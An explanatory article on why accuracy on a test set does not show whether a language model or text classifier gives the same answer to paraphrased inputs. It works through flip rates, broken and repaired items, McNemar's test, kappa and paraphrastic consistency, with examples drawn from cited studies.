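# Why accuracy on a test set does not guarantee that a language model answers paraphrased inputs consistently

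## What accuracy measures and what consistency measures

Developers usually judge a language model by its accuracy, the share of test questions it gets right. Accuracy doesn't measure consistency, which is whether the model gives the same answer when a question is reworded. A model can have much more of one than of the other. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on reworded questions from four standard tests. Accuracy typically changed by five percentage points or less, but in the worst case rewording changed whether the answer was marked correct on 23% of the questions.

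### Text classifiers and test sets

The difference is easiest to see in text classification. A text classifier assigns each piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, or labels. A mail filter, for instance, labels each message "spam" or "not spam". *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, treats sorting mail and grading homework as the same kind of task, since both assign a category to an input.

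Developers can turn a language model into a classifier by fine-tuning it or by prompting it. To fine-tune a model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which is already pretrained on raw text, they add a small output layer that scores each label, then train the whole model on labeled examples. The resulting classifier can only return one of those labels. To prompt a large language model such as GPT-4o, they write an instruction that names the permitted labels, add the text, and read the label from the reply. The instruction may include a few worked examples, but the model undergoes no further training.

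*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) found that fine-tuned models did as well as prompted large models on four common classification tasks, and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay.

A fine-tuned classifier receives only the text, while a prompted model also receives instructions, which can be reworded while the text stays the same. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024) studied the effect of such rewording in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, because a researcher who labels tweets or party manifestos with a prompted model has to choose one phrasing of the instructions and could easily have chosen another.

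Whichever design they choose, developers need texts with known labels that the model did not see in training. Valdes Gonzalez used 25,000 film reviews from the IMDB collection for training, 12,500 for checking progress during training, and another 12,500 as the test set for the final test. The model predicts a label for every item in the test set, and the developer compares each prediction with the correct label. Accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of predictions. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a model with 40 correct and 10 incorrect predictions has an accuracy of 40/50, or 80%.

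Accuracy counts each test item once, in the wording its author happened to use. It estimates how often the model is right about texts of that sort, but includes no results for the same item in a different wording.

### One complaint in two wordings

Suppose a shop uses a classifier to send complaints to the right department, with the labels "billing", "delivery" and "faulty product". A customer writes, "I ordered one lamp and you charged me twice." The classifier predicts "billing", which is correct. Another customer with the same problem writes, "You took the money for my lamp two times, though I ordered only one." The classifier predicts "delivery".

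The second message is a *paraphrase* of the first, a rewording that keeps the meaning, so the correct label stays the same. *Equivalent inputs* are two or more inputs that should receive the same answer. They include paraphrases and inputs that differ only in format or order, when the difference doesn't affect the meaning, such as brackets in place of a colon. A *perturbed set* is a copy of a test set with each item replaced by an equivalent input. A *flip* is a change in the predicted label between two equivalent inputs, here from "billing" to "delivery". *Consistency* is the degree to which a model gives the same prediction on equivalent inputs, whether or not the prediction is correct.

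The classifier could have treated the two complaints in several ways. The correct label is "billing" throughout.

| Prediction for the first wording | Prediction for the second wording | First one correct? | Second one correct? | Same prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| billing | billing | yes | yes | yes |
| billing | delivery | yes | no | no |
| delivery | billing | no | yes | no |
| delivery | delivery | no | no | yes |
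| delivery | faulty product | no | no | no |

Accuracy compares a prediction with the correct label, while consistency compares two predictions with each other. Filling in the two columns on correctness therefore requires knowing that the complaint belongs under "billing", but filling in the last column requires only the two predictions.

An ordinary test set would contain only one of the two complaints. If it contained the first, the classifier that switched to "delivery" on the second would get full credit. In the second-to-last row, the classifier is consistent but wrong both times. In the bottom row, it is also wrong both times, but its answer changes with the wording, which accuracy doesn't measure.

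Measuring consistency requires that the two inputs be equivalent, instead of requiring a correct label. If the second customer had asked where the lamp was, "delivery" would have been the right answer, and the change of label would not have been an error.

Real models can be consistent but inaccurate, or the reverse. In *Accurate, yet inconsistent?*, Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2021) fine-tuned a small model, Electra, to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. It learned to answer "equivalent" every time, so its consistency was 100%. Its accuracy was 68.4% because that share of the pairs was equivalent.

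The same researchers also tested natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. They swapped the order of the two sentences but kept each sentence's tag ("Premise:" or "Hypothesis:"), so the meaning did not change. RoBERTa-large was 90.0% accurate on the original order but kept its prediction after the swap in only 64.3% of cases. Five human annotators were less accurate, at 77.3%, but gave the same answer in both orders 96.0% of the time. The comparison is rough because each annotator saw only 30 items, and RoBERTa was trained on only one order, which makes the swap harder for the model than for a person.

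### Invariance tests

Checking a language model by comparing its predictions with each other owes much to Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*. They worried that test sets often contain the same biases as the training data, so that accuracy overstates how well a model will do in use, and that a single overall figure makes it hard to see where the model fails. To address this, they developed CheckList, a method and software tool that borrows from ordinary software testing.

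Metamorphic testing helps when a tester does not know the correct output. For example, a tester who does not know the sine of 1.2 can still check that a program gives the same value for the sine of π − 1.2. The *invariance test* in CheckList applies this idea to text. The tester makes a change that should not affect the correct label, and the model fails if its prediction changes. CheckList's two other kinds of test use simple examples with known labels and changes that should push the prediction in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet to an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

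An invariance test needs no correct labels, so Ribeiro and colleagues could run it on unlabelled airline tweets. They tested commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which rate a text as positive, negative or neutral, and fine-tuned versions of BERT and RoBERTa. When they replaced one place name with another, such as Cuba with Canada, Google's service failed in 20.8% of cases, Amazon's in 14.8% and Microsoft's in 7.0%. RoBERTa was 94.8% accurate on SST-2, a standard sentiment test, but failed in 10.2% of cases when the testers replaced neutral words with other neutral words. SST-2 consists of phrases from film reviews rather than tweets, so part of that failure rate may reflect unfamiliar material.

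The place names also show that equivalence depends on the task. Cuba and Canada are different countries, so the two tweets are equivalent only when the task is to judge whether the writer is pleased. Jang and colleagues therefore objected that the approach does not carry over easily to other tasks. "How many people are there in London?" and the same question about Seoul have different answers, so a person would have to inspect each change. Paraphrases reduce this difficulty because they are meant to keep the whole meaning, not just the part that one task depends on. Faghih and colleagues, who use paraphrases, still credit the invariance tests of 2020 with formalising the principle.

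### The definition and experiment of 2021

A year later, in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Elazar, Kassner and colleagues defined consistency as the ability to "make consistent decisions in semantically equivalent contexts", a definition that many later studies adopted. They stated that consistent answers need not be correct, and they measured correctness as a separate objective.

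Their experiment used cloze queries, sentences with a blank for the model to fill. The same television network completes both "Homeland originally aired on ..." and "Homeland premiered on ...", so a consistent model should fill both blanks with the same name. The researchers collected 328 such sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as a person's place of birth and a product's maker. They inserted thousands of subjects into the patterns and gave the resulting queries to seven models from the BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT families, without fine-tuning. Models often fill such a blank with a word that fits the sentence but is not a possible answer, such as "tv" in place of a network. The researchers therefore let a model choose only from the possible answers for each relation, such as a list of cities, which also made the task easier. For the consistency score, they kept the 31 relations in which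 each subject has just one correct answer. They compared the model's answers for every pair of wordings, calculated the share of pairs that agreed for each relation, and averaged these shares.

The scores ran from 49.8% for the smallest ALBERT model to 61.1% for the large version of BERT, so the models gave inconsistent answers on about 39% to 50% of the pairs. *Simpler becomes Harder* (Anschütz, Mosca and Groh, 2024) gives the range as 39% to 51% of "samples", but its upper figure is slightly higher than the original scores support. The word "samples" is also easy to misread, because the percentages refer to pairs of wordings, and a single fact with eight wordings contributes 28 pairs.

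Average consistency conceals wide variation between types of fact. Large BERT gave the same answer to both wordings in 92% of pairs about capital cities, but in 44% of pairs about the owners of companies and other things. Some of the inconsistency came from facts the model had not learned, for which its answer may change with the wording. Elazar and colleagues partly separated out this effect by comparing facts that large BERT got right in at least one wording, where its consistency was 65.2%, with facts it never got right, where it was 48.1%. Even for the facts it got right at least once, about a third of the pairs disagreed.

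The study also included a baseline that ignores the subject and always gives the most common answer for the relation. It was right 23.1% of the time and consistent 100% of the time. Within each language model, accuracy and consistency had a correlation between 0.67 and 0.82, which is far too weak for either to serve as a measure of the other. Large BERT answered 48.1% of the queries correctly in their standard wording, but it gave the correct answer in every wording for only 29.5% of the facts.

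That definition applied to pretrained models filling in blanks. Anschütz and colleagues adapted it to classifiers, calling a classifier consistent if it assigns the same label to both versions of a text. They compared the labels for news sentences and other texts with the labels for simplified versions, and deliberately did not check whether either label was right.

### Other meanings of the word

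Researchers use "consistency" to mean several things. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Consistency in Language Models* and found no commonly agreed definition, and some studies gave none. Agreement across paraphrases is usually called semantic consistency.

Logical consistency concerns inputs that differ in meaning but constrain one another. For example, a model that labels "a golden retriever is a dog" and "every dog is a mammal" as true must also label "a golden retriever is a mammal" as true to be consistent. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022) treat logical consistency as its own category in *BECEL*. Consistency across repeated runs concerns whether a model gives the same answer when it receives the same wording several times. Barrie and colleagues score this separately from the effect of rewording.

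## How equal accuracy scores can hide changed predictions

For example, a developer might have a mail filter that labels each message "spam" or "not spam", and a test set of 1,000 messages. The developer paraphrases every message to make a perturbed set, then runs the filter on both sets.

| | Right on the paraphrase | Wrong on the paraphrase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right on the original** | 840 | 60 (broken) | 900 |
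| **Wrong on the original** | 60 (repaired) | 40 | 100 |
| **Total** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The filter gets 900 messages right in each version, so its accuracy is 90% both times. But when the wording changed, 60 messages went from right to wrong (*broken* items) and 60 went from wrong to right (*repaired* items). The two accuracy scores don't show that the filter changed its prediction on 120 messages, or 12% of the test set.

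### Broken and repaired items

When the developer subtracts one accuracy from the other, the 840 messages that the filter got right in both versions cancel out, because they add the same amount to each score. The 40 that it got wrong in both add nothing to either. Only the broken and repaired items are left:

- difference in accuracy = (broken − repaired) / all items
- share of items whose correctness changes = (broken + repaired) / all items

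Here the change in accuracy is 0/1,000, and the share of items whose correctness changed is 120/1,000. With only two labels, that share is also the flip rate, since the filter switches labels exactly when it goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A one-point drop in accuracy could mean that 10 items went from right to wrong and none went the other way, or that 65 went from right to wrong and 55 went from wrong to right.

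*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses the same table to compare a large language model with a version that needs fewer resources to run, for instance because it stores its numbers less precisely. Both models answer the same test set. The arithmetic is the same when the wording changes instead of the model. Faghih and colleagues, who changed the wording, describe the apparent stability of accuracy as often "a statistical byproduct of offsetting errors".

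### How much change two accuracy scores allow

Let *a* be the accuracy on the original set, *b* the accuracy on the perturbed set, and *x* the share of items the model gets right in both. The broken items then make up *a* − *x* of the total, the repaired items *b* − *x*, and the items wrong in both 1 − *a* − *b* + *x*. The share of items whose correctness changes is the sum of the broken and repaired shares, *a* + *b* − 2*x*.

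The two accuracy scores determine *a* and *b* but not *x*. Still, *x* can't take just any value, because none of the four shares can be negative:

- *x* can be no larger than the smaller of *a* and *b*. At that value the share of changed items is at its lowest, |*a* − *b*|.
- *x* can be no smaller than 0, and no smaller than *a* + *b* − 1. At the larger of these two values the share of changed items is at its highest, which is the smaller of *a* + *b* and 2 − *a* − *b*.

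In an appendix, *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives the lower limit in another form by showing that two decision makers whose accuracies differ by *d* can both be right or both be wrong on at most 1 − *d* of the items. The following table gives both limits for a few pairs of scores. Its last column gives the expected share of changed items if the model's errors on the paraphrases were independent of its errors on the originals.

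| Accuracy on the two sets | Lowest possible share of changed items | Highest possible share | Share if the errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 70% and 70% | 0% | 60% | 42% |
| 90% and 90% | 0% | 20% | 18% |
| 92% and 88% | 4% | 20% | 18% |
| 99% and 99% | 0% | 2% | 2% |

If a model scores 90% on both the original and paraphrased versions of a test, anywhere from none to one in five of its answers could have changed. Very high accuracy does limit inconsistency, since a model that gets only 1% of items wrong in each version can change its answers on at most 2% of them. At 70% accuracy, it could change its answers on up to 60%.

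The last column also matters for judging the 12% in the mail example. The filter was right both times or wrong both times on the other 88% of the messages, but two accurate sets of predictions overlap in this way on many items by chance alone, because each is right most of the time. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) dealt with this problem in *Beyond accuracy: quantifying trial-by-trial behaviour of CNNs and humans*, when they compared people with image-recognition networks that had sorted the same pictures. The overlap to expect by chance is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), where *a* and *b* are the two accuracies, or 82% if both are 90%.

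To correct for chance, they used Cohen's kappa, an older measure of agreement between raters, and applied it to whether each answer was right or wrong instead of to the labels. Kappa divides the overlap beyond chance by the largest possible overlap beyond chance. For the mail filter, this is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or one third. A kappa of 1 would mean that the filter failed on exactly the same messages in both versions, and 0 would mean that failure on the original made failure on the paraphrase no more or less likely.

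Kappa is not fully independent of accuracy either. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that kappa is undefined when both accuracies are 100%, because the formula then divides by zero, and that it cannot be high when the two accuracies are far apart. According to the formula in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, its maximum is (1 − *d*)²/(1 + *d*²), where *d* is the difference between the accuracies. If they differ by 20 points, kappa cannot exceed 0.62.

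### McNemar's test

A developer might hope that a significance test would reveal the 120 changed predictions. The usual test for two accuracies measured on the same items dates from 1947, when the statistician Quinn McNemar published it. Its statistic is

(broken − repaired)² / (broken + repaired).

For the mail filter, the statistic is (60 − 60)²/120 = 0, so the test shows no difference. If 80 items had broken and 40 had been repaired, it would have been 13.3, far above the 3.84 that statisticians usually require. With 5 broken and 5 repaired, it would again have been 0. The test therefore gives the same result whether a model changes 10 predictions or 120, as long as the gains and losses are equal.

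The test is working as intended, since its purpose is to check whether one accuracy is really higher than the other. If neither is, a changed item is equally likely to be broken or repaired. Kübler and colleagues therefore count each broken item as heads and calculate how often a fair coin would give that many. They recommend leaving out items that are unlikely to change, because unchanged items don't affect the result. Removing the 880 unchanged messages from the mail example would leave the statistic at 0 but raise the share of changed items from 12% to 100%.

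They also object to Dutta and colleagues' 2024 proposal to use flips as a sign that a model has deteriorated. They found that flips often occur even when nobody has meaningfully altered the model. Rounding errors can differ with the hardware or with the other requests in the same batch, and this sometimes changes an answer. Properly testing the difference in accuracy, by contrast, can reveal a real loss of as little as 0.3%.

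That is a good argument about whether a model has become worse. It is weaker when the question is whether the model treats two wordings of one message alike, because the 60 repaired messages do not help the people who sent the 60 broken ones. Still, the objection means that some flips between an original and its paraphrase may not be caused by the paraphrase.

Changed predictions also make accuracy harder to compare. Kübler and colleagues show that, when the true accuracies are equal, the variance of the measured difference is the share of changed items divided by the number of items. For 1,000 messages, the standard deviation is 1.1 percentage points if 12% change and less than half a point if 2% change. In the mail example, where both measured scores are 90%, the true accuracies could therefore differ by about two points in either direction.

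### Moves from one wrong label to another

The shop's complaint classifier has three labels, one more than the mail filter. Suppose that it produces the same table as the mail filter, and that 15 of the 40 complaints it got wrong in both versions are billing complaints that it first labeled "delivery" and then "faulty product". The classifier has then flipped on 135 complaints instead of 120, a flip rate of 13.5%. Because both labels are wrong and score zero, neither the accuracy scores nor an item-by-item comparison of right and wrong can show these 15 flips.

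With three or more labels, the upper limit on the flip rate is 2 − *a* − *b*, or 100% if that is less. For two accuracies of 90%, the limit is still 20%. For two accuracies of 30%, at most 60% of the items can change between right and wrong, but all of them can flip. Changes from one wrong label to another, which don't affect accuracy, can therefore be most common in inaccurate models. Qwen-3 1.7B, which Faghih and colleagues tested on factual questions, is an extreme case. It was right on 1.1% of the questions in their original wording and on 0.6% when scored by its most common result across all wordings, so at most 1.7% of the questions could have changed between right and wrong. Yet the two results differed for 21.8% of the questions. Nearly all of these changes were between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which the researchers counted as separate labels.

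Researchers can separate the two kinds of flip if they report three scores for each pair of wordings. Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan (2022), in *CARETS*, did so for models that answer questions about pictures:

- *accuracy*, the share of all answers that are right, counting both wordings
- *self-consistency*, the share of pairs in which the model gives the same answer twice, right or wrong
- *comprehensive accuracy*, the share of pairs in which both answers are right

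Accuracy minus comprehensive accuracy is always half the share of pairs that change between right and wrong. In the mail example, the difference is 90% − 84% = 6%, half of 12%. On multiple-choice questions whose phrasing or option order was changed, one of the models, LXMERT, had an accuracy of 59.0%, a self-consistency of 69.7% and a comprehensive accuracy of 47.3%. The share of pairs that changed between right and wrong was therefore 2 × (59.0% − 47.3%) = 23.4%. LXMERT gave two different answers to 30.3% of the pairs, so for about 7% of the pairs it gave two different wrong answers.

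The number of flips also depends on what counts as a separate label. If the solution to a math problem is 14, an evaluator can mark 12 and 15 both as "wrong" or record them as different answers. Faghih and colleagues did both. Some strong models looked stable when their answers were scored only as right or wrong, but those answers still varied under the finer labels.

### Paraphrastic consistency

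Testing one paraphrase per question gives only one comparison, although the question could be worded in many other ways. In *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) asked how likely a model would be to receive the same credit if a question's author had chosen different words.

Srikanth and colleagues wanted to separate two reasons for a wrong answer. A child who fails a word problem that requires adding 7 and 7 may be unable to add, or may have misunderstood the story. An ordinary test doesn't show which, but if the child solves the same problem when the teacher words it differently, the child probably misunderstood the first wording. The researchers therefore collected several paraphrases of each problem. A problem and its paraphrases form a *paraphrase set*, which they call a bucket.

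Their measure, *paraphrastic consistency* or P_C, is the probability that a model is right on both or wrong on both of two paraphrases of the same problem. To derive it, let θ (theta) be the model's accuracy within one paraphrase set. If a model is right on 80% of the wordings of a problem, θ is 0.8 for that problem. For two wordings drawn at random:

- the chance that the model is right on both is θ²
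- the chance that it is wrong on both is (1 − θ)²
- the chance that it is right on the first and wrong on the second is θ(1 − θ)
- the chance that it is wrong on the first and right on the second is also θ(1 − θ)

The four chances add up to 1, so the first two together equal 1 − 2θ(1 − θ). Averaging over all problems, which statisticians write as E[...], gives

P_C = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)].

The derivation also explains why equal accuracy scores are so common. The last two probabilities on the list, for a broken item and a repaired one, are equal for every value of θ. If the original wordings and the paraphrases are equally difficult, broken and repaired items will balance on average no matter how often the model changes its answers. Equal accuracy on a perturbed set therefore suggests that the paraphrases were no harder than the originals, but it is not evidence that the model is consistent. A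 clear drop in accuracy points to a systematic difference between the two sets, such as awkward paraphrases or original questions that the model saw in training.

### Variance due to wording and variance due to the problem

Srikanth and colleagues connect P_C to a second quantity, the share of the variation in a model's results that comes from wording. Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the overall accuracy is A, the variance of these scores is A(1 − A). By a standard result, the law of total variance, this splits into two parts:

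A(1 − A) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ).

The first part is the average variance within a paraphrase set, which is due to wording because nothing else differs within a set. The second part is the variance of θ between sets, which arises because some problems are harder for the model than others. P_C is 1 minus twice the first part. Dividing the first part by the total gives the proportion of variance attributable to paraphrasing.

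Three imaginary models show how the split works. Each answers five problems in five wordings, and each has an accuracy of 80%.

| Pattern of right answers | E[θ(1 − θ)] | P_C | Share of variance due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four problems right in every wording, one wrong in every wording | 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Three problems right in every wording, one right in three wordings, one right in two | 0.096 | 0.81 | 60% |
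| Every problem right in four of its five wordings | 0.16 | 0.68 | 100% |

The first model can't solve one of the five problems, however it is worded. The last model can solve all five but fails each in one wording. A developer would need very different remedies for the two, perhaps more knowledge for the first and more varied training text for the last, but an ordinary test would give both an expected score of 80%.

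The last row is also the lowest value that P_C can take at this accuracy. The part of the variance due to wording can't be larger than the whole, so E[θ(1 − θ)] is at most A(1 − A), and

P_C ≥ 1 − 2A(1 − A).

With A = 80%, the floor on P_C is 1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.68. The floor is 0.50 at 50% accuracy, 0.82 at 90%, and 0.905 at 95%. A P_C of 0.85 is therefore good for a model with 50% accuracy, poor for one with 90%, and impossible for one with 95%. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and plot P_C against accuracy with the floor marked.

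The floor equals the overlap that Geirhos and colleagues expect by chance when both accuracies are equal. Rescaling P_C so that the floor is 0 and perfect consistency is 1 gives exactly the share of variance *not* due to wording, which is 40% in the middle row of the table.

P_C depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong. With three or more labels, it therefore misses changes from one wrong label to another, just as accuracy does. This did not affect Srikanth and colleagues, whose tasks had two possible answers. They also decided against using the model's confidence in place of its correctness, because a model may have low confidence either when it did not understand the wording or when it could not solve the problem, and they hoped to separate the two.

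### Estimating P_C from a handful of wordings

Nobody can test every possible wording, so researchers estimate θ from a few. The simplest method, which Srikanth and colleagues use, is to put the observed accuracy of each paraphrase set straight into the formula. This method makes a model look somewhat more consistent than it is.

Suppose a model is right on four of five wordings. The formula gives 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This is the same as counting all 25 ordered pairs of wordings. The model is right on both wordings in 16 pairs and wrong on both in 1, which gives 17/25 = 0.68. But five of the 25 pairs match a wording with itself, so they always agree. Among the 20 pairs of different wordings, the model is right on both in 12 and wrong on both in none, which gives 12/20 = 0.60.

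The formula gives only (*n* − 1)/*n* of the disagreement between different wordings, where *n* is the number of wordings. With five wordings its result is a fifth too low (0.32 instead of 0.40), and with eight it is an eighth too low. Srikanth and colleagues had seven to nine paraphrases of most problems, so the correction is small, and a P_C of 0.90 in their results corresponds to roughly 0.89 for pairs of different wordings. With only two wordings per problem, the formula would give half of the disagreement.

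A small sample can give a result of 0.60, below the floor of 0.68 for an accuracy of 80%, because the floor applies to the true θ over all possible wordings. If θ were 0.8 for every problem, the model would get five out of five on some problems and three or fewer on others, and the average over different pairs would approach 0.68.

Measures of label agreement also differ in whether they pair each wording with itself. Faghih and colleagues report an "IID-mismatch rate", the chance that two independently drawn wordings receive different labels. Their formula, 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each label, includes these self-pairs. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) counts only pairs of different wordings. If *V* is the number of wordings and *n* the number that receive a given label, the agreement for one item is the sum of *n*(*n* − 1) over all labels, divided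 by *V*(*V* − 1). The two formulas can therefore give different figures for identical predictions.

### Consistency scores on a small grid

P_C is one of many scores researchers use when they have several wordings of each item. The grid below shows the complaint classifier's predictions for five complaints, each in its original wording and four paraphrases. The correct label for all five complaints is "billing".

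| Complaint | Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 | Paraphrase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | billing | billing | billing | billing | billing |
| 2 | billing | billing | billing | delivery | billing |
| 3 | delivery | billing | billing | billing | billing |
| 4 | billing | delivery | delivery | billing | delivery |
| 5 | delivery | faulty product | delivery | delivery | faulty product |
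| **Accuracy** | **60%** | **60%** | **60%** | **60%** | **60%** |

The classifier has the same accuracy in every column. The other scores vary widely.

| Score | Definition | Value on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of accuracy | Accuracy in the best column minus accuracy in the worst | 0 points |
| Pairwise agreement | Share of pairs of different wordings that receive the same label, averaged over items | 60% |
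| P_C, from different pairs | The same, but comparing right and wrong instead of labels | 72% |
| Sets with more than one label | Share of items that receive at least two different labels | 80% |
| Mismatch with the majority answer | Share of items whose label in the original wording differs from their most common label | 40% |
| Strict accuracy | Share of items that are right in every wording | 20% |
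| Best-case accuracy | Share of items that are right in at least one wording | 80% |

*Spread of accuracy* misses every change that cancels out within a column. Between the original wording and the first paraphrase, complaint 3 goes from wrong to right, complaint 4 goes from right to wrong, and complaint 5 moves from one wrong label to another, but the column total stays at three. The spread is also the gap between the best and worst wordings, so a single bad wording can determine it. Hejabi and colleagues prefer the standard deviation across wordings for this reason, but on the grid both measures are zero.

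*Pairwise agreement* detects all of these flips, but it doesn't measure whether the answers are right. Complaint 4, which the classifier sometimes gets right, and complaint 5, which it never does, both score 40%. Hejabi and colleagues therefore report agreement together with F1, a measure of correctness that gives weight to rare labels. They chose not to correct agreement for chance because kappa-type scores can be low when one label is very common, even if the model's answers hardly vary.

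P_C is 12 points higher than pairwise agreement on this grid, entirely because of complaint 5. The classifier gets that complaint wrong in every wording, so P_C counts it as perfectly consistent.

The *share of sets with more than one label* does not distinguish complaint 2, where one of five predictions differs, from complaint 4, where the labels are split three to two. Faghih and colleagues call this score the non-determinism rate and add two others that reflect how evenly the labels are split. One is the average share of wordings that receive an item's most common label, which is 76% on the grid. The other is entropy, which is zero when all labels are the same and rises as they spread out.

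*Mismatch with the majority answer* identifies complaints 3 and 4. It misses the changes in complaints 2 and 5, where the answer to the original wording matches the majority, and its result would change if one of the paraphrases had been the original. The majority answers are right for three of the five complaints, the same number as in the original wording, so comparing accuracies would again show no difference. Faghih and colleagues also report changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right separately. Here, one of the three complaints that the classifier got right in the original wording has a wrong majority answer, and one of the two it got wrong has a right majority answer.

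*Strict accuracy* combines correctness and consistency. When there are only two wordings, it is the same as the comprehensive accuracy of Jimenez and colleagues. A low value doesn't show whether correctness or consistency is lacking. For example, the model answers complaint 2 correctly in four wordings and complaint 5 in none, but both count as failures.

*Best-case accuracy* makes the opposite mistake by giving full credit for one right answer. Faghih and colleagues treat it as a sign of knowledge that the model has but can't always retrieve, and they call the difference between best-case and strict accuracy the reliability gap. They reason that a model has almost no chance of guessing the right answer when it can write anything. That holds for open questions but not for classification. A model that guessed at random between two labels would get at least one of five wordings right on 97%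 of items, and with three labels it would do so on 87%.

Some of these scores also depend on how many wordings the researchers try. As wordings are added, strict accuracy can fall but not rise, while best-case accuracy and the share of sets with more than one label can rise but not fall. If a model had a 90% chance of being right on each wording of every item, independently of the others, its strict accuracy would be 59% with five wordings and 35% with ten. Pairwise agreement doesn't tend to rise or fall as wordings are added, provided no wording is compared with itself, so it is easier to compare between studies.

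Researchers can also measure the spread in accuracy within each question, so that gains on one question can't cancel losses on another. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) presents each multiple-choice question in three wordings and shuffles the answer options into several orders, which gives the model an accuracy between 0 and 1 for each wording. Its XParaCon score is the negative base-2 logarithm of the standard deviation of these three accuracies, averaged over all questions before taking the logarithm. An average standard deviation of 0.25 gives a score of 2, and each additional point means half the deviation. But the score depends only on whether answers are right or wrong, so a question that the model always gets wrong counts as perfectly consistent, even if it chose different wrong options.

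## How equivalent inputs are made, and how other causes of a changed answer are ruled out

If a paraphrase changes the meaning of an input, the model may be right to change its answer, so the flip rate partly measures the quality of the paraphrases. In 2021, Qi and colleagues used an automatic system to rewrite standard test texts in the style of tweets, poetry or the Bible. For most texts, at least one of the new styles changed a classifier's prediction. But Anschütz and colleagues point out that, according to human readers, the correct label had changed for many of the rewritten texts.

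Prompted models' answers can also change for two reasons unrelated to meaning. The models usually generate text partly at random, and their replies are sometimes in a form that the scoring program can't read.

### Four ways to rewrite an input

People can rewrite the inputs. Anschütz and colleagues used sentences that people had simplified for readers who find ordinary text difficult. In their illustrative example, "conference" becomes "science meeting". Human rewriting produces natural text, but it is slow, and writers may omit information or add explanations. The classifiers changed more predictions when the simplification was stronger, which could be a reaction to the wording or to lost information. Anschütz and colleagues found only a weak correlation, about 0.35, between the amount of editing and the number of classifiers that changed their prediction. This is some evidence against lost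 information as the main cause, but their measure counts changed characters, so deleting a "not" barely affects it even though the meaning is reversed.

Automatic paraphrasing takes much less work than paraphrasing by hand, because a language model can rewrite thousands of inputs in a few hours. However, the model may answer a question instead of rewording it. *VWEN* (2026) reports that some small Vietnamese paraphrasing models turned 16% to 26% of questions into statements that asserted an answer. The rate was below 1% in models whose training data included paraphrased questions.

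Word substitution replaces words with synonyms, such as "quick" with "swift". A program can do this from a list, but few words are interchangeable in every context. Srikanth and colleagues rejected a paraphrase that changed someone's "high school friends" to "alumni from high school", because alumni need not be friends.

Mechanical changes affect only layout, punctuation or order. A program might double a space, put quotation marks around a question or reorder the answer options. These changes are the least likely to alter the meaning, but they cover only a small part of how people's writing varies. Reordering can still change the meaning, for example when the two sentences of an inference problem are swapped and no tags mark which is the premise and which is the hypothesis.

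*perturber* (Tran, 2026) compares such methods with a tool that offers 68 kinds of change. A large language model, Llama-3.3-70B, judged whether the original and altered texts meant the same. It approved every change of layout, every change of convention (such as a different style of quotation mark) and every addition of spaces or quotation marks at the ends of the text. It approved 74% of word-level changes, which also include typos and dropped words, but only 15% of the changes that Tran had designed to alter the task, so it was not approving everything.

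A judge of this kind still makes mistakes. It approved an automatic rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France", even though a question that begins that way is unlikely to ask for the name of a city. Tran also worried that a judge might approve two texts merely because they looked alike, so Tran measured how many characters each change affected, since a high approval rate is informative only if the text has changed substantially.

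Rewording a prompted model's instructions raises the same problem. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares five versions of the instructions for multiple-choice questions. One changes the order by putting the instruction before the question, another adds three worked examples, and another asks the model to write out its reasoning. The correct answers stay the same, but the worked examples and the request for reasoning give the model extra help, so a changed answer in either case is not evidence that the model reacted to wording alone.

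### The human paraphrases in ParaNLU

Srikanth and colleagues needed several reliable paraphrases of each problem to estimate P_C, so they built ParaNLU, a dataset of 7,782 human paraphrases of 1,000 reasoning problems, taken in equal numbers from four sources.

In the first source, the model reads the beginning and end of a short story and chooses the more plausible of two middle sentences. In the other three, which cover scenes, everyday events and social norms, it decides whether a new fact makes a claim more or less likely. For instance, the claim that a woman is bowling a strike becomes less likely if the ball falls in the gutter.

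The researchers used a filtering algorithm to divide the problems into easy and difficult ones, and took 125 of each from every source. Within each group, they chose problems across the full range of a fine-tuned RoBERTa model's confidence in the correct label. The resulting sample had a much higher proportion of problems that were hard for RoBERTa than an ordinary test set, so they later reweighted the results to match the original test sets.

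They then defined a *label-preserving paraphrase*, which must meet three conditions:

- it has the same correct label as the original
- it does not contradict the rest of the problem
- it still fits the situation that the original describes

The definition deliberately does not require identical meaning. If a man is standing at a supermarket checkout and the claim is that he is smiling, "The man got a discount" makes the claim more likely. "The man saved 10% with a coupon" adds two details, but it is allowed because it describes the same sort of event and supports the claim for the same reason.

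Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, wrote the paraphrases. They saw the whole problem but reworded only the part that the model had to judge, such as the new fact about the discount. To encourage variety, the page showed them, as they typed, how much their wording overlapped with the original. For each problem, three workers each wrote three paraphrases.

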